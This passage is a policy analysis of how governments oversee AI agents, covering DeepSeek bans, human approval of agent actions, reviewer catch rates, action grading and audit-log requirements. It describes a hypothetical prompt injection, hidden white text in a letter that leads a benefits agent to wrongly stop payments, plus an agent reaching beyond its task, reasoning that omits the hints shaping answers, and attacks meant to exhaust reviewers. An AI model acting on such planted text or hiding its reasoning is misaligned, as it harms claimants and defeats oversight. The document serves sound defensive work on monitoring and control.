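**Local hosting** gives up the least capability. OpenAI began offering to store business customers' data in the UK in October 2025, and the Ministry of Justice was an early customer. The department gets nearly the same product as other customers, though new models and features can arrive later in a local region. But the US CLOUD Act applies according to who controls the data, so US authorities can still demand data that OpenAI stores in the UK.

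Encryption protects data sent to an AI model less well than it protects stored data. A government can encrypt its archives with keys that only it holds, so a cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. But a model can't summarize an encrypted letter, so the text has to be readable on the machine that processes it. Confidential virtual machines, which keep memory encrypted, reduce the exposure but require trust in the chip's maker. An air-gapped copy of the model would keep the vendor from reading the data or switching the model off remotely. This would only help for a while, though, and the government would be left with an aging model on a limited number of chips.

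**Open-weight models** are models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A government that runs one on its own machines doesn't need the developer's cooperation, and no foreign court can order the developer to hand over conversations it never received. How much capability the government gives up depends heavily on which models it will accept. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers want. A government that rules out Chinese weights therefore has to accept a larger gap in capability.

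Governments that rely on **national models** usually give up the most capability. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods all public. It is useful for studying how such systems work, but its largest version has 70 billion parameters and it never matched the best closed models. Canada has a stronger commercial candidate in Cohere, a Toronto company that signed an agreement with the federal government in August 2025, but Cohere has far less money and computing power than the leading American companies.

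A national AI model may still depend on foreign developers. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using Alibaba's weights saved most of the cost of training, but the program still depends on other developers for the base of its next model.

The practical choice for most governments is to use American models for everyday work and keep a weaker model on local machines for tasks that can't be interrupted.

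### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in late January 2025. By early February, the US Navy and NASA had told staff not to use it, Texas had banned it from state devices, and Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries had restricted it. Canada restricted it on government mobile devices the same month. Belgium banned it across its federal services in September, citing the risks of data sent to DeepSeek, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*.

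Australia's order, issued on February 4, 2025, covered DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". Stephanie Foster, the head of Home Affairs, cited the company's extensive data collection and the possibility that a foreign government could direct what happened to the data (InnovationAus, *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*). Australia had restricted TikTok in 2023 over similar concerns. In October 2025, it created a general Deny List of products that agencies must remove, with exemptions for purposes such as law enforcement (Cyber Daily, *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework*, 2025).

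The concern about data was well founded. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. In January 2025, the security company Wiz also found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories that anyone on the internet could access.

The United States at first restricted foreign AI piecemeal. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 barred the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, as well as covered AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The ban also applies to companies performing defense and intelligence contracts (Freshfields, *AI supply chain and security*).

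Civilian agencies had no common rule until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to remove DeepSeek. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that DHS issued the order in late July 2026 but made it public only on October 19. The order covers DeepSeek's models and any technology developed using them. DHS did not specify the threats that prompted it, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026).

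One possible motive, unrelated to agencies' data, is concern about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of doing this to their models. In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. That may justify trade sanctions, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's model is unsafe for an agency to run, and it wouldn't explain an order that names only one of the six developers.

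China's foreign ministry accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" (Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The security case against the hosted service is strong enough to rebut this accusation, but the accusation is harder to rebut for the models themselves while the US government does not disclose its reasons.

### Running downloaded weights

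Suppose an Australian state agency wants to translate 10,000 letters from residents. If staff paste them into DeepSeek's app, the letters go to the company's servers, and the Chinese state may gain access to them. If the agency instead downloads DeepSeek's weights, runs them on its own server and blocks outgoing connections, nothing goes to China, because the weights can't open a network connection by themselves.

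The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts an open-source model if the agency runs it locally, takes suitable precautions, and can inspect "the entire codebase". South Australia has a similar exemption. In Victoria, police and regulators with a reason to use the DeepSeek app itself must do so on a separate device, with only public information.

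Victoria's inspection condition is of limited use. The code that runs a model is fairly short and worth reviewing, because some model files and their accompanying scripts can execute hidden commands when loaded. But the model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like code. DeepSeek also hasn't published its training data, so an inspector can't see what the model learned from.

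Local hosting therefore does not fix any faults in the model's behavior. The American government tests that found DeepSeek-based agents more likely to follow malicious instructions also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the effect was probably an accident of training, but unintended flaws are just as dangerous.

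The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. That is also true of closed American models, and open weights are in some ways easier to check. Testers can run them as often as they like, examine their internal workings, and know that the file won't change. For the translation job, the agency could compare a sample of the results, including letters that mention Taiwan or Tibet, with another model's. An agent that writes software or can change records would need much more testing, and a sensible agency would probably choose another model.

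Agencies may also be running Chinese models without knowing it. Anyone can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. The American ban on technology developed using DeepSeek's models appears to cover R1 1776, even when it runs on a server in the United States. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes such third-party products as a major tracking challenge. An agency can't enforce the order unless vendors disclose which model they started from, so contracts should require this disclosure.

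The future supply of Chinese open-weight models is also uncertain. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July 2026 that the US government was preparing action against Chinese AI companies while the Chinese government considered export restrictions that could cover open weights. An agency's existing copy would keep working, but it would become outdated if the agency could not get newer versions.

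Any of these governments can easily justify banning DeepSeek's hosted service. Banning its weights makes sense for AI agents and security-critical code, but much less sense for translation on an isolated server. The broader American ban is simple to state and does little harm to US agencies, because the best closed models are American. The same ban would hurt Australia or Canada more, since the strongest open-weight models are their best fallback if they lose access to American models.

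## When a person must approve what an agent does

Australia's standard lets agencies choose between approving an agent's steps and watching it with the power to intervene. Officials tend to use "human in the loop" for both, as well as for checking an agent's finished work and for having a named person answer for the results. Promising only a human in the loop therefore commits an agency to little, because these four arrangements catch different mistakes and need very different numbers of staff.

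Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to check whether claimants still qualify. The agent misreads a bank statement, concludes that a claimant earns too much and tries to stop her payments.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens to the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Agrees to the stop before it happens | She loses nothing, if the official spots the error |
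| Review afterward | Checks finished work, or a sample of it | She goes without money until someone reaches her case |
| Power to stop | Watches the agent and can halt it | She has probably lost her payments, but later claimants may be spared |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Someone must explain the error, though nobody need have looked for it |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation this person prevents harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons they authorize an action, and in machine learning their corrections help train the model. Someone who uses an agent at work may have all three roles at once while also trying to do their own job.

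### What the budget office requires

The main American rule is memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets minimum practices for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
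- access to education, housing, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government services;
- health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including information marked as sensitive or classified.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, among them decisions on benefits and on federal hiring. For any high-impact use, an agency must:

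- test the AI before deployment, if necessary by querying the vendor's service and observing the answers;
- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the AI reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the AI for harm and for changes after deployment;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
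- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The memo calls for "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". That phrase mixes several of the arrangements in the table and doesn't specify when a person must approve an action in advance. In a footnote, OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring advance approval would be a mistake. The high-impact label also applies to a whole use of AI, so it doesn't help an agency decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval.

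The practices do not bind intelligence agencies, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the pilot exemption is new, and that the Biden administration's 2024 memo also required public notice and let people opt out of some uses.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

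Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 deployed uses and pulled back four others. Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Hardly any agency had used a waiver. This may be because an agency can avoid all the practices at once by deciding that a use isn't high-impact, a decision that needs no annual renewal.

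### An agent that only prepares the file

Suppose the benefits agency now takes away the agent's power to stop payments. The agent gathers the claimant's records, writes a two-page summary and recommends an outcome. An official then signs the decision.

OMB's memo can be read either way on whether an AI use is high-impact when an official signs the decision. Under one footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. But under the memo, a use can also be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The official's signature therefore doesn't determine whether the use is high-impact, and the agency has to ask what she relied on.

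An agent that summarizes cases for a reviewer is most likely to be high-impact when it saves her the most time. If she has 40 minutes for each case and reads the bank statements herself, the summary is a convenience. But if her managers expect 60 cases in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each and will mostly read the summary. The agent's work is then a principal basis for her decision, which meets the definition of high-impact even if the decision has other principal bases.

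Even a careful official depends on the agent to retrieve every relevant document. If it misses a letter in which an employer corrected an income figure, she could check every page in front of her and still make the wrong decision.

### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, faced the same question on August 27, 2026. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, and the agency thought others were being "overly cautious" about using AI to speed it up. In OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), its director, Scott Kupor, listed four uses as generally not high-impact:

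- drafting job announcements and related documents;
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening;
- checking a file for gaps before a final offer;
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied the decision's justification herself. The inquiry is "functional, not formal", so a use is high-impact if officials in practice ratify the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, even if the procedure includes a review step. Software that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the high-impact category, provided an official can trace each score to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers. The memo gives OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency must still make and document its own determination.

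Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that tools that produce summaries and recommendations for evaluating applicants would be exempt from the minimum practices. He told FedScoop that these outputs will have "a pretty big bearing on an employment decision" (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)).

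OPM is right about job announcements, which specialists have to validate anyway. Its test for résumé screening is sound too, but few officials will have time to meet it. Properly reviewing 400 applications at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. An official in a hurry will probably read the applications that the AI ranked highest and skim the rest, so she is least likely to notice a qualified person whom the AI wrongly rejected. OPM asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to rejections. An agency that does this properly already does much of the monitoring that a high-impact label would require.

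### Too few people to approve everything

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a Washington conference in October 2026 that human review was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff or contractors to do it. He wanted agents to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

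His conditions were that agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and that an agency should let them run alone only if it has a good framework for managing risk, has analyzed its networks, keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside, and continuously monitors both the networks and the tools.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and favored keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, and said that whoever does so is still responsible for what happens. His comparison supports accountability, which Rojas's plan could accommodate. Rojas was giving up approval before each action, and the arithmetic supports that choice.

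If an agency's agents take 10,000 actions a day and an official needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours each without a break. If the agency sends only 2% of the actions to a person, the 200 checks would take under seven hours, or about one person's day. The escalated actions will be the harder ones, but even at ten minutes each they would need only four or five people.

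The other 9,800 actions go ahead without review. If one in 200 is wrong, the agents make 49 mistakes a day. Checking a random sample would help an agency find common faults, but it wouldn't prevent a rare disaster. Checking 100 of these actions each day takes a little over three hours and has about a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake in a five-day week. But if the agents make only one disastrous error per 10,000 actions, the same sample has about a 5% chance of including one that week.

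### How much reviewers catch

The evidence suggests that the 42 reviewers would miss many of the mistakes this comparison assumes they would catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

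Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own systems, so a wrong approval would have done them little harm. Officials deciding real cases might do much better, but even if they caught four times as many dangerous actions as the testers did, they would miss nearly half.

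In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the standard checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They had usually done more than the required check, but the extra checks were often generic, such as rerunning an example that was bound to work. In 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an agency can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people caught the fault and 5.8 when they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, but two minutes per action still looks optimistic for anything complicated.

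The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click for "yes" but a form for "no" will therefore encourage people to say yes.

Training may help people judge when to trust an algorithm's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 West Point cadets on a hypothetical target identification task. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the gap may not come from their training. They also hadn't already approved many requests that day, as someone overseeing an agent might have.

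The main difficulty with agents is the volume of actions a person must review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for when agents act faster than people can review, which can happen well before anything visibly fails. Attackers may exploit this, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve without reading. Reviewers who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating them and keeping them in practice.

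Requiring a person to approve every action would cost the agency 42 salaries and still let many errors through. A few reviewers with time to read would probably be more useful, if the agency sends them the right cases.

### Grading an agent's actions

Least privilege comes first, because nobody has to approve an action the agent cannot take. An agent that checks incomes has to read and write to the case it is working on. It does not need to delete records, email outsiders or change its own permissions, so the agency should block all three.

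For each action that remains, the agency can ask whether it could undo a mistake in time and how much harm the mistake would do. It should answer from the claimant's point of view. A clerk can restore a stopped payment in a minute, but the claimant may already have missed her rent. The table applies these questions to the benefits agent.

| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Stakes | Human role |
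|---|---|---|---|
| Read the open case file | Nothing to undo | Low | Sample afterward |
| Save a draft letter | Yes | Low | None until someone wants to send it |
| Correct an address | Yes, until the next mailing | Moderate | Review the same day, before the change takes effect |
| Send a routine letter | No | Moderate | Approve in small batches |
| Stop a payment | Only after the claimant has gone without | High | Approve each one after reading the source documents |
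| Delete a case record | Perhaps not | High | None, because the agent has no permission |

Anthropic grades harm in a similar way, from zero for overwriting a scratch file to ten for irreversible damage to a whole company. It is confident in the automated check but advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Small errors add up, so each grade also needs a limit on how many actions an agent may take before someone checks its work. Fixing 5,000 wrong addresses is much harder than fixing one. The power to stop an agent is little help without such limits. Agents that take 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day take about 21 a minute, so they will take about 200 more if a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a problem and halt them.

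Because reviewers' attention is scarce, an agency can also have them approve plans. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of that gap is appropriate because most single requests are harmless, but people also seem to read plans more closely. The agency then has to make sure the agent keeps to the plan, for example by granting only the permissions the plan requires.

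Ordinary software outside the model should look up each action's grade and hold any action that needs approval. Microsoft has proposed that agents escalate uncertain actions as well as higher-impact ones. That is a useful addition, but an agent that has misread a bank statement may not register any uncertainty.

### The temptation to classify downward

A graded scheme gives agencies a reason to put actions in the lowest grade they can defend, because they assign the grades themselves and a high grade means more work. M-25-21 already creates this incentive. In April 2026, Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices that M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies across government listed 110 uses that they had determined were not high-impact,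 even though the uses fell into a presumed high-impact category.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the AI uses in agencies' 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. For more than half of those 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of the downgraded tools helped triage threats at FBI field offices. Eight other uses were newly labeled high-impact in 2025.

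Some of the changes were probably correct, so this is not wholesale evasion. A general office assistant like Copilot is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But a tool that ranks the threats an FBI agent reads can determine what happens to people even though it makes no final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is harder to evade, but it would also cover a tool that only corrects the spelling in a decision letter, and agencies that have to do impact assessments for such tools will not assess other tools carefully.

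A better safeguard is to set the grades for common actions centrally, so that stopping a payment, for example, needs approval at every agency. Someone outside the program could also be allowed to raise a grade, but not lower it. Agencies could also measure whether their reviews work. Each month, a benefits office could add a few files with known errors to those it sends officials, and withdraw them before any decision takes effect. If officials approve most of these files, they are ratifying the agent's work, and the use is high-impact by OPM's test.

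## What an agent's log must record

To review samples of an agent's work or undo its mistakes, an agency has to know what the agent did. This requires an *audit log*, a protected record of who or what took each action, when, and with what authority.

Security staff watch logs for signs of trouble. In mid-2023, a federal agency noticed suspicious activity in its Microsoft 365 audit logs and reported it to Microsoft and CISA. The activity came from Chinese hackers who had been reading officials' email. Investigators later use logs to work out how far an intruder got, and managers use them to decide who is responsible for a mistake. The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* therefore asks for enough detail to establish which events occurred and "who or what caused them".

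Ordinary security logs work fairly well for people. If an entry shows that a caseworker's account opened a file at 10:16, an investigator can ask her why she opened it. But if an agent used her login, the entry looks the same, and she may not know the file was opened. Asking the model helps little, because it keeps no memory of the run and would only produce a plausible explanation. According to Enterprise Security Tech, allied governments have warned in guidance on agents that a compromised agent could approve payments or change contracts "while appearing legitimate in audit logs".

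### The 2026 logging memo

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), issued as memo M-26-14 on May 22, 2026, sets the current federal logging rules. It gives agencies two objectives. *Continuous event monitoring* means spotting and responding to unusual activity as it happens. *Threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics* means reconstructing what an intruder did and recovering from it. For the first, agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months. For the second, they must keep logs retrievable for a year, though staff may first have to copy them out of an archive.

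The memo covers every system run by an agency or by a third party on its behalf, except national security systems and certain other military and intelligence systems. PubKGroup interprets the third parties as probably including cloud vendors and contractors. This matters for agents because the vendor often holds part of the agent's log.

Agencies report what share of their systems has reached each level of a maturity scale. The dates below count from August 20, 2026, when CISA published the technical guidance the memo ordered.

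| Level | Share of inventoried equipment and software with usable logs | Retention | Protection of logs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months | None specified | December 18, 2026 |
| 2 | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypted in storage | February 16, 2027 |
| 3 | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Also encrypted in transit and regularly checked for changes | July 6, 2027 |
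| 4 | 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Also temporary access only, and two approvals before disposal | None |

A system's overall level is its lowest score on any element. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a blog post from a contractor that sells help with the memo, points out that the six-month minimum still applies at Level 3, even though the retention column lists only three months of searchable logs.

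The memo also lists 11 activities that logs must support, such as determining which identity performed an operation and which files it opened, changed or destroyed. If an agent uses a caseworker's login, the log meets the identity requirement by recording her name. None of the 11 activities covers the instructions an agent was following. The memo mentions AI only as something attackers use and as a tool for analyzing logs.

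### Looser rules at lower cost

M-26-14 replaced M-21-31, a 2021 memo issued after the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks through a tampered software update. The old memo required agencies to keep logs in active storage for 12 months and in cold storage for another 18, according to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the top logging level, Federal News Network reports. OMB says it changed the rules because storing "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

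In October 2025, Bill Wright, then at the software company Elastic, urged the government to take the opposite approach and make agencies stream every type of log to a central location in real time, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*. His colleague John Harmon praised the new memo when it appeared. Elastic sells software for searching logs and could gain from either approach.

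Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, objected mainly to the timing. OMB rescinded the old rules before CISA had written its guidance. "Moving from that to nothing is not ideal," Leiserson said in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*. He expected that for six months or more, agencies would have little reason to budget for logging. The gap was about as long as he expected. CISA published its guidance on the last permitted day, and agencies' plans were not due until November 18, nearly six months after the old rules ended. It is unknown whether any agency's logging got worse in the meantime.

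The shorter retention period is also a risk. The tampered SolarWinds update began reaching customers around March 2020, and nobody discovered it until December. Under the new minimum, logs from the first months would have been archived but still retrievable. If an intrusion lasted more than a year, its earliest logs could be deleted before anyone discovered it.

OMB's choice is still defensible for bulky network data, because a rule that most agencies fail to meet protects little. That argument is much weaker for AI agents, whose logs can be small.

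### What CISA added for agents

CISA's Logging Reference Architecture goes further than the memo, calling for agencies to log users' prompts, system prompts, model outputs, the agent's decisions and actions, and the model's lineage (which model it is and where it came from). Barmettler adds that the record must include enough context to distinguish normal behavior from a bypassed guardrail or a manipulated prompt. Agencies must adhere to the architecture by the memo's deadlines, but it is a framework for making decisions and leaves the details to them.

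CISA warns that agencies may collect logs they cannot use. According to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026), a connected source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has been reduced to summaries. Many agencies send all their logs to one analysis system, and CISA advises against keeping the only lasting copy there. If that system shortened long prompts to save space, for example, it might cut off the sentence that misled the agent.

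### One wrong decision, reconstructed

Suppose a benefits agent recommends stopping a claimant's payments and an official approves. The claimant then calls to say she has no wages. The eight fields in the table give a sufficient record of the agent's run.

| Field | Entry for this run | What the agency loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Income-check agent 7, using its own account | It can't separate the agent's actions from the caseworker's |
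| Person it acts for | The caseworker assigned to the claim | It can't tell who started the run or whether she had the authority |
| Model version | A new model, in use for nine days | It can't rerun the case or tell whether the new model is at fault |
| Instructions | "Check whether this claimant still qualifies", plus version 12 of the agency's standing instructions | It can't tell a bad request from a good one badly carried out |
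| Documents read | A bank statement, two old letters and a new letter from the landlord | It can't find text that misled the agent |
| Tool calls and results | A blocked request for the brother's file; a payroll search that found no employer; a proposal to stop payments | It can't see that the agent had evidence against its own conclusion |
| Approvals | An official agreed after 35 seconds without opening the statement | It will probably blame the software alone |
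| Refusals | The permission software turned down the request for the brother's file | It won't know that the agent tried to go beyond its task |

An investigator can now reconstruct the run in order. The caseworker asked a routine question. The agent read the bank statement, which showed three deposits of $900 from the claimant's brother. It also read the landlord's letter, which contained a line of white text telling any AI to count every deposit as wages. The agent tried to open the brother's file, but the permission software blocked it. It then searched the payroll records, found no employer and recommended stopping the payments anyway. The official approved the recommendation in 35 seconds.

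This establishes the order of events but not the cause, since the agent might have misread the statement regardless of the letter. The investigator can rerun the case with the same model, instructions and documents, ten times with the white text and ten times without it. If the agent recommends a stop nine times in the first set and once in the second, the hidden line very probably caused the error. She can then search other runs for the same sentence and restore any payments it stopped.

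An agency can't rerun a model that the vendor has retired, so it should ask for continued access to old versions in its contract. A model's written reasoning is worth keeping as a clue, but it can't replace a rerun. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model often didn't mention the hint in its reasoning.

*What do security teams get wrong about agentic access logging?*, from the machine-identity trade publication NHIMG, describes the common mistake of logging tool calls without the prompt or the policy decision behind them. In this case, the log would show a payroll search and a stopped payment with nothing to connect them. NHIMG also notes that no universal standard yet sets the fields for an agent's log, so an agency has to specify them when it buys the product.

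The log entry for an approval should include what the official saw. If the screen showed only "Income over limit" and a button, the agency needs to fix the screen before it disciplines anyone.

### The agent's own identity

The first two fields require the agent to have its own identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), begun in February, supports industry standards for agents, open protocols that let them work together, and research on how an agent can prove its identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary.

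*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed proposals on identity. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a particular user, attach logged actions and their outcomes to the agent's identity, and track where its prompts and data came from. An investigator could then trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains.

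Much of the technology exists. One of the standards NIST is considering is OAuth, which many websites already use to let one application reach a user's account in another. At the benefits agency, it could work like this:

1. The caseworker logs in and starts the agent.
2. An identity service checks both of them and issues a *token*, a digitally signed pass that names the caseworker and the agent and lists what the agent may do, such as reading one claimant's file for 20 minutes.
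3. The agent presents the token to the case system, which checks it and logs both names.
4. The token expires, and the agent's access ends.

Many organizations take a shortcut instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on comments about the concept paper, describes people giving agents their own passwords or running agents under their own accounts on their own computers. The agent can then impersonate the user and do anything the user can do. Others give agents permanent access keys, which work for anyone who finds them. Under any of these arrangements, even a detailed log may misidentify who acted.

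The concept paper leaves open whether an agent should keep a fixed identity or get a new one for each task. A temporary identity is easier to restrict, but a fixed one lets an agency notice when the same agent has been making mistakes for weeks. An agency can get both benefits by giving each agent a permanent name and each run its own number. The paper also leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

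*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans to build a demonstration with commercial products and publish a guide to it. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. Agencies that deploy agents now will have to choose an identity system before the guide is published.

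### What the log costs to store

OMB's cost argument hardly applies to agents' logs. Suppose an agency's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, each run makes 40 calls to a model or tool, and each call adds five kilobytes of text, or roughly 800 words. The log would grow by 2 gigabytes a day (10,000 × 40 × 5 kilobytes), or 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Loading it into security analysis software costs more than plain storage, but even at $5 a gigabyte, a year's log would cost about $3,650. Keeping the log for the 30 months that the 2021 rules required would take about 1.8 terabytes.

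A careless design can make the log far larger. An agent usually sends the model the whole history with each call. If the software logs that history every time, the fortieth call alone takes up 200 kilobytes, and the total rises to 41 gigabytes a day. Storing each new piece of text only once avoids this. Copying scanned documents into the log would add even more. Four two-megabyte scans per run would take up 80 gigabytes a day, or about 29 terabytes a year.

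The log should hold each document's checksum and a reference to the original, which stays in the case system. The case system has to keep old versions. If someone later replaces the landlord's letter with a clean copy, the checksum will show that the file is different, but it can't be used to recover the white text.

A claimant may also appeal after the year ends. M-26-14 sets only a minimum retention period, and other retention duties, such as those for public records, still apply. CISA's architecture distinguishes searchable and retrievable data from *immutable* data, which nobody can alter. Logs of runs that affected someone's benefits belong in immutable storage until the time for appeals has passed.

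### Staff privacy and sensitive content

The log used to clear up the claimant's case also records that an official spent 35 seconds on it. A manager could use these times to rank everyone in the office by speed, or read a caseworker's prompts to see how often she needed help. Staff who expect this may return to unapproved tools, which keep no log the agency can see.

An official who approves stopping someone's payments has little claim to privacy in that decision, so the agency should always record approvals. Officials have a stronger claim to privacy in their prompts, because people think aloud in them. The agency could let security staff see times, tools and blocked requests by default, but require a case number and a second person's consent before anyone reads the text of a prompt. It should also log each time someone does so, and tell staff in advance what it will and won't use the log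 for.

The log also puts claimants at risk. A case system can limit each caseworker to the claims assigned to her, but a central log collects passages from everyone's bank statements and medical letters in one place. NIST warns that access keys also often turn up unprotected in logs. With 10,000 runs logged a day, one stolen password could expose more people than a break-in at any one office.

M-26-14 creates another way for logged data to leave an agency. After a known or suspected compromise, the agency must give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. Ordinary logs consist mostly of account names and network addresses, but an agent's log might also contain a claimant's psychiatric history, which the FBI would then receive even though it needed the logs only to investigate the compromise.

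Redaction helps, and CISA's architecture calls for it at a controlled point in the pipeline. Software can safely remove passwords and Social Security numbers. Removing all the text from outside documents would protect claimants better, but it would also delete the white text in the landlord's letter, the most important evidence in the case. It is better to encrypt the full text separately from the rest of the record, with keys that only a few investigators can use. The FBI could then get the times, accounts and addresses without the medical letters.

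### Keeping the agent away from its own log

CISA describes logging infrastructure as a "security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection" and corrupt evidence. An agent with broad permissions could cause such a compromise without any intruder, for instance by deleting log files to free space on a full disk.

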